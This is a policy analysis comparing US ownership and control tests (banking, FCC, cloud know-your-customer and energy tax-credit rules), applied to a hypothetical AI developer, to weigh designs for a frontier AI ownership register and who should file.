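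The cloud provider would have collected every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it logged in from. It would then have worked out which customers and beneficial owners were foreign, and verified the identities of only those. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too much work for providers.

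In the example, Corran would be checking Larkfield, a customer in which it owns 20%. Corran probably knows Larkfield better than a stranger would, but it also has a commercial reason not to ask a business partner awkward questions. Audits of the providers' checks would help, and Commerce asked whether it should require them. Some companies that had commented on an earlier version thought the checks would fail because malicious customers know how to get past them.

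An either-or rule also takes more work than a single test, because the filer has to trace the stakes and assess control every time, even when the first search has already identified someone to report.

### Presumptions that strengthen with the stake

Banking law uses a more gradual method. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises companies that control American banks, so it has to decide what control means. By statute, a company controls a bank if it can vote 25% or more of any class of the bank's voting shares, controls the election of most of the bank's directors, or has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. Congress added the third condition in 1970 because investors could arrange their holdings to fall just short of the first two.

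For decades, investors below 25% had trouble predicting whether they met the third condition. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) replaced some of the guesswork with presumptions. By statute, an investor with less than 5% of the votes is presumed not to control the bank. Above 5%, the larger the voting stake, the less additional power an investor needs before the Federal Reserve presumes control.

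| Stake in a class of voting shares | The Federal Reserve presumes control if the investor also... |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | has a quarter or more of the directors |
| 10% or more | has over a quarter of the seats on a committee that can bind the company, or asks other shareholders for their votes to elect a quarter or more of the board |
| 15% or more | has its representative in the chair |
| 25% or more | needs nothing else, because the statute treats this as control |

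Business ties also count toward control. In its 2019 proposal, the Federal Reserve would have presumed control when an investor had 5% of the votes and its business with the company made up at least 10% of either side's annual revenue or expenses. That threshold fell to 5% for an investor with 10% of the votes and to 2% for one with 15%. The Federal Reserve reasoned that a large supplier or customer has a way to influence the company and a financial reason to try. Many commenters thought these thresholds too low, and some warned that strict presumptions would discourage banks from investing in technology start-ups. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Final Rule for Determining “Control”* (2020) lists nine kinds of relationship in the final version, any one of which creates a presumption of control if it is large enough for the investor's share of the votes.

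A presumption is not a final decision. If the Federal Reserve issues a preliminary finding, the investor has 30 days to propose ending the relationship, apply for approval, or contest the finding and request a hearing.

These rules give an odd list for Larkfield because they measure each class of shares separately. Suppose the ten-vote, one-vote and non-voting shares form three classes. Each Dunlin fund owns a third of the 72 one-vote shares, so each has control on its own. Dunlin Capital, which votes both funds' shares, has two thirds of the class. Sedge qualifies through the board. Novak owns the whole ten-vote class and can outvote everyone else, but she would not be listed because the rules cover only control by companies. Anyone who adapted them for AI would need to include individuals.

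Corran has no votes, so the Federal Reserve would presume that it does not control Larkfield, however much compute it supplies. If Corran converted four of its 20 shares into one-vote shares, it would have four of the 76 shares in that class, or 5.3%. Compute surely makes up more than a tenth of Larkfield's expenses, so under the 2019 figures those four votes, out of 156 in total, would make Corran a presumed controller. The tiers make the jump at 25% less abrupt but add smaller jumps below it.

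An AI register could fix this problem by basing the tiers on shares of any kind. Corran's 20% stake and its supply contract would then count together, which is how a competition authority would want to see them. Such a register could also presume control more readily than banking law does, because a mistake would do less harm. A company wrongly found to control a bank has to accept inspections, financial requirements and limits on its other businesses, whereas a wrong presumption in a register would add one extra name and perhaps a paragraph of explanation.

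### A yes-or-no declaration first

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms and broadcasting, asks most companies a single question about ties to "foreign adversaries" and requires details only from those that answer yes. The requirement comes from its final rule, *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026). The current list of foreign adversaries is China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The rule took effect in June 2026, but the FCC left the date of the first filings to a later notice.

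The FCC sorts licence holders into three groups by risk. Companies with the most sensitive licences, such as those for undersea cables, must state whether they have foreign ties. A second group, mostly holders of wireless licences, files only if they do. A third group, which includes amateur radio operators, is exempt from the first round. Silence from the second group is hard to interpret, because a company that files nothing may have no foreign ties or may never have heard of the rule.

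The answer is yes if a person or company from one of the listed countries has the power, by any means, to decide important matters. The FCC treats anyone holding 10% of the votes or equity as having that power. A filer that disputes this must still answer yes and then prove its case with "clear and convincing evidence". A filer that isn't sure must also answer yes.

After a yes, the company must report:

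- everyone who holds 5% or more of its equity or votes, directly or through others, and everyone with a controlling interest
- each one's address, percentage, and citizenship or country of organisation
- a diagram of the ownership chain
- which foreign adversary is involved, and how

If all of Larkfield's investors were American, Larkfield would answer no and name nobody. If Dunlin Two had its headquarters in Hong Kong, its 24% would make the answer yes, and Larkfield would have to name Novak, both funds, Dunlin Capital, Corran and Sedge. That is the fullest list that any of the four designs produces, and companies without foreign ties would never have to prepare one.

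The reduced reporting would make the filings less useful for other purposes. For example, a competition authority would learn nothing about Corran's stake in an all-American Larkfield. A false no is also harder to detect than a false list, because it gives officials no names to compare with other records. The FCC can deter false answers with the threat of revoking a licence, and according to Latham & Watkins' *FCC Expands Oversight of Licensees and Other Regulated Entities Subject to Foreign*, it also adopted a faster procedure for doing so. An AI registry would lack this deterrent, because a developer that has only registered has no licence to lose.

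Companies and campaigners disagreed about almost every part of the design, and they would make the same arguments about an AI rule. A technology trade group wanted a 50% threshold, while the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, wanted 5%. The router maker TP-Link argued that the declaration would force companies to label themselves or their owners as adversaries, violating their right to free speech. The FCC replied that it was asking only for facts and that companies could add their own explanations. The label will still have consequences, because the FCC (2026) intends to publish a list of licence holders under foreign adversary control.

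The security company SentinelOne wanted the question to cover commercial dependence and critical supply contracts. The FCC refused, reasoning that every major global company is in some sense subject to Chinese influence and that officials would learn little from such a broad question. This limit is sensible for telecoms but would leave a large gap in AI. If Corran were a Hong Kong company, Larkfield would have to answer yes because of Corran's 20% stake. If Corran then sold the stake but kept supplying the compute and holding the weights, Larkfield could probably answer no.

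### Limits on debt and contracts

The energy tax-credit rules that Congress passed in July 2025, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, deal with dependence more directly. A company can lose its credits if certain foreign entities, mainly ones tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, have too much influence over it. Any one of these is enough:

- one such entity owns at least 25% of the company
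- several such entities together own at least 40%
- the company has issued at least 15% of its debt to them
- one of them can directly appoint a director or senior executive
- the company pays one of them under a contract that gives it effective control over a plant or its production

The debt limit makes it harder to avoid the rule by replacing shares with loans. Suppose two of Mere's four lenders were Chinese state banks. Together they would own 40% of Mere and meet the second condition, although neither would reach 25%. If they gave up their shares and lent Mere the same amount instead, they would probably meet the third condition, the debt limit. But that limit applies to debt that the company issued to such entities, so a Chinese bank that bought an American bank's loan to Mere might fall outside it.

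If Corran were one of these foreign entities, its 20% stake in Larkfield would be below both ownership limits, so the outcome would depend on its contract with Larkfield. An agreement that let Corran decide when Larkfield could train, or what it could do with the resulting model, would look like effective control, while an ordinary rental agreement would not.

A government that wanted to apply these limits to owners of every nationality would have to drop the 40% condition. The shareholders of any company together own all of it, so a combined limit makes sense only for a group with something in common. The other conditions could stay. Sedge would be reported because it appoints directors, and a large lender would be reported even if it owned no shares.

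### The lists side by side

| Test | Whom Larkfield would name |
|---|---|
| 5% of shares | Novak, Dunlin One, Dunlin Two, Corran |
| 25% of shares | Nobody, or Dunlin Capital if the funds count together |
| 50% of shares | Nobody |
| Majority of votes | Novak |
| Right to appoint most directors | Sedge |
| 25% or substantial control (cloud-customer proposal) | Novak and probably the person who runs Dunlin Capital |
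| Federal Reserve presumptions | Sedge, both funds and Dunlin Capital |
| FCC declaration, if the answer is no | Nobody |
| FCC declaration, if the answer is yes | Novak, both funds, Dunlin Capital, Corran, Sedge |
| Energy tax-credit limits, applied to all nationalities | Sedge; Corran if its contract gives it effective control; Novak if votes count as ownership |

In its second stage, the FCC asks for both 5% holders and controllers, so it covers everyone in the structure who has either a large stake or real power. None of the questions depends on foreign ownership, so a government could put them to every frontier developer. It could keep the short declaration for smaller companies, because officials would take too long to read their full answers.

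No row mentions Mere or Corran's copy of the weights. Better ownership tests would not reveal either, because Mere does not own Larkfield and the copy is not a share. To learn about them, officials would have to ask different questions or ask somebody else.

### Whether to regulate companies or models

Most AI laws determine who has to comply based on a model's characteristics. California and New York, for example, use 10^26 operations of training compute together with a revenue floor. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply based on the company's characteristics instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They were writing about safety rules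 in general, but an ownership register also has to define its coverage by model or by company.

Their first argument is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. It improved its answers by working through problems for longer, which uses compute after training. Caputo (2025) similarly cited growing evidence that developers were relying less on pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, and warned that this would undermine rules tied to pretraining.

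They also think compute is too hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count the compute used for synthetic data, failed runs that restart from a saved copy, and learning that continues after release. Lawmakers may also have to decide what to do when a covered model designs a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold. Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states with the same threshold could disagree about the same model. Developers would have a reason to choose the answers that kept them just below the threshold.

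Ball and Ramakrishnan's third argument concerns risks that no single model creates. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its systems. It might combine a powerful model with a weaker one that contains knowledge of dangerous biology. A rule that applied to one model at a time would not cover these risks. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of something else the bank does. Drugs rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to regulate them one by one.

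The case for a company-based rule is even stronger for ownership, because shareholders own companies rather than models. A developer with ten models would otherwise have to file the same list of shareholders ten times. A company-based rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could divide up its models however it liked in its published descriptions of how they should behave, as long as every public model had one. A register could allow the same freedom with weights, as long as every unreleased set appeared somewhere in the developer's filing.

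#### Objections and replies

Supporters of compute thresholds can answer part of this with detailed counting rules like those of Casper and colleagues, which would settle many of the definitional questions if different states adopted the same ones. Such rules would not help with the first argument, because even a perfect count would be of little use for assessing a small model that reasons for a long time.

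Model-based rules also have wide political support. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a separate legal category for the most advanced systems as one of the few ideas on which industry and government have mostly agreed. That agreement is useful in practice, but it covers only the need for a category, which a government could define by company instead of by model.

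One objection Ball and Ramakrishnan consider is that a developer might split its spending among several companies so that none exceeds $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, for instance with banking law's common-control tests, and that an attempt would be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

The reply is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of defining control. Suppose Larkfield spends $700 million a year and a sister company spends another $500 million. Novak has most of the votes in both, while Sedge appoints most of the directors only at Larkfield. A test based on votes gives the two companies the same controller, so their combined $1.2 billion makes them a covered developer. But a test based on board appointments may treat them as unrelated, in which case neither has to file. A company-based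 trigger therefore needs a definition of control to determine which companies must file, before anyone identifies their owners.

The second objection is that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier, which a high spending threshold would leave out. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer, although they think the largest developers would still need their own rules. This is a serious limit for an ownership register. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a start-up with a secret backer could complete several before spending $1 billion.

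Spending is not as easy to measure as the paper implies, either. Google buys chips for both its search engine and its models, and someone has to divide the cost between them. Corran might have received its 20% of Larkfield in return for compute, in which case Larkfield would have paid no cash for its largest expense. A rule would need a way to value such deals, and developers would have an incentive to choose a low figure, as they do with compute.

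It is also unclear whether a money threshold would last longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier companies to change more slowly than models do, which seems right about which companies are at the frontier but less so about how much they spend. OpenAI plans to spend about 50 times Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold on compute alone in 2026. A figure that covered only a handful of firms in 2025 would soon include many companies that are far from the frontier.

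Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a compromise in which one large model brings a developer under the law and the duties then apply to the whole company. New York's ownership rule already works roughly like this. If New York replaced its revenue floor with a spending test, and covered companies that met either that test or the compute trigger, the rule would also reach a developer that had trained a model like o1-mini but never a larger one. It would also reach start-ups with large budgets and no sales, which New York now leaves out.

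A company-based approach can also give part of the work to a private body. Lawfare describes proposals for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. It would have a government supervisor and be subject to appeal in the courts. Lawfare acknowledges the fear that the industry would capture such a body. Ownership filings would add a further difficulty because they would contain the investment agreements of members that compete with one another, so officials would be better placed to receive them.

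### Who should file

A rule aimed at large developers would cover Larkfield but might leave out the other two companies in the example, because Mere trains no models and Corran might only rent out machines. Each of the four possible filers knows things that the others don't.

| Possible filer | In the example | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield | Its charter, its investors' rights, and which companies it has given its weights | Who owns the chips |
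| Chip owner | Mere | Its shareholders, its loans and the terms of the lease | Who trains on the chips |
| Operator | Corran | The site, the number of chips and the names of its customers | Who stands behind Larkfield's other investors |
| Holder of weights | Larkfield and Corran | Its own copies and who can open them | Whether other copies exist |

The developer should file the list of its owners because it already has the charter and investment agreements, and it can ask Dunlin Capital who runs the funds. But it also has the strongest motive to conceal a backer, so officials need some of the same facts from a source it does not control.

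The operator can supply some of these facts. It should report the cluster, the title holder and any customer above a size trigger, because those facts are about a site and its machines. Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaints about model-based triggers mostly don't apply here, since a cluster stays in one place and officials can count its chips. The trigger would still need updating as chips improve.

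The operator is also the only practical filer when the developer is abroad. A foreign developer may be beyond the reach of an American registry and still rent chips from an American company. The Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to report a foreign customer's identity whenever the customer used their service to train a large model that could help with cyber attacks. Providers would also have had to collect the same reports from foreign resellers of their capacity and cut off any that refused. The proposal could not have covered a developer that owned its cluster, and it would not have counted an American provider's foreign subsidiary as a provider.

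Corran's stake in Larkfield makes the operator less useful as an independent source. If the two companies agreed on a false story, their filings would match. Mere's filing would help a little, because it would show who financed the chips and that Corran owns part of both the chip owner and the developer. But Mere needs to file only when it buys or sells a large number of chips, or when its owners or main lenders change. For a company with one lease, that may be once every few years.

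Holders of weights should not have to file just for having a copy. For an openly released model, everyone who had downloaded it would have to file. For an unreleased one, the only holders likely to comply are those the developer has authorised, and the developer can list them itself. A host such as Corran could state in its own filing that it has a copy and whether its engineers can read it. If Larkfield left Corran off its list, or Corran reported a copy that Larkfield believed it had deleted, officials would have a specific discrepancy to ask about.
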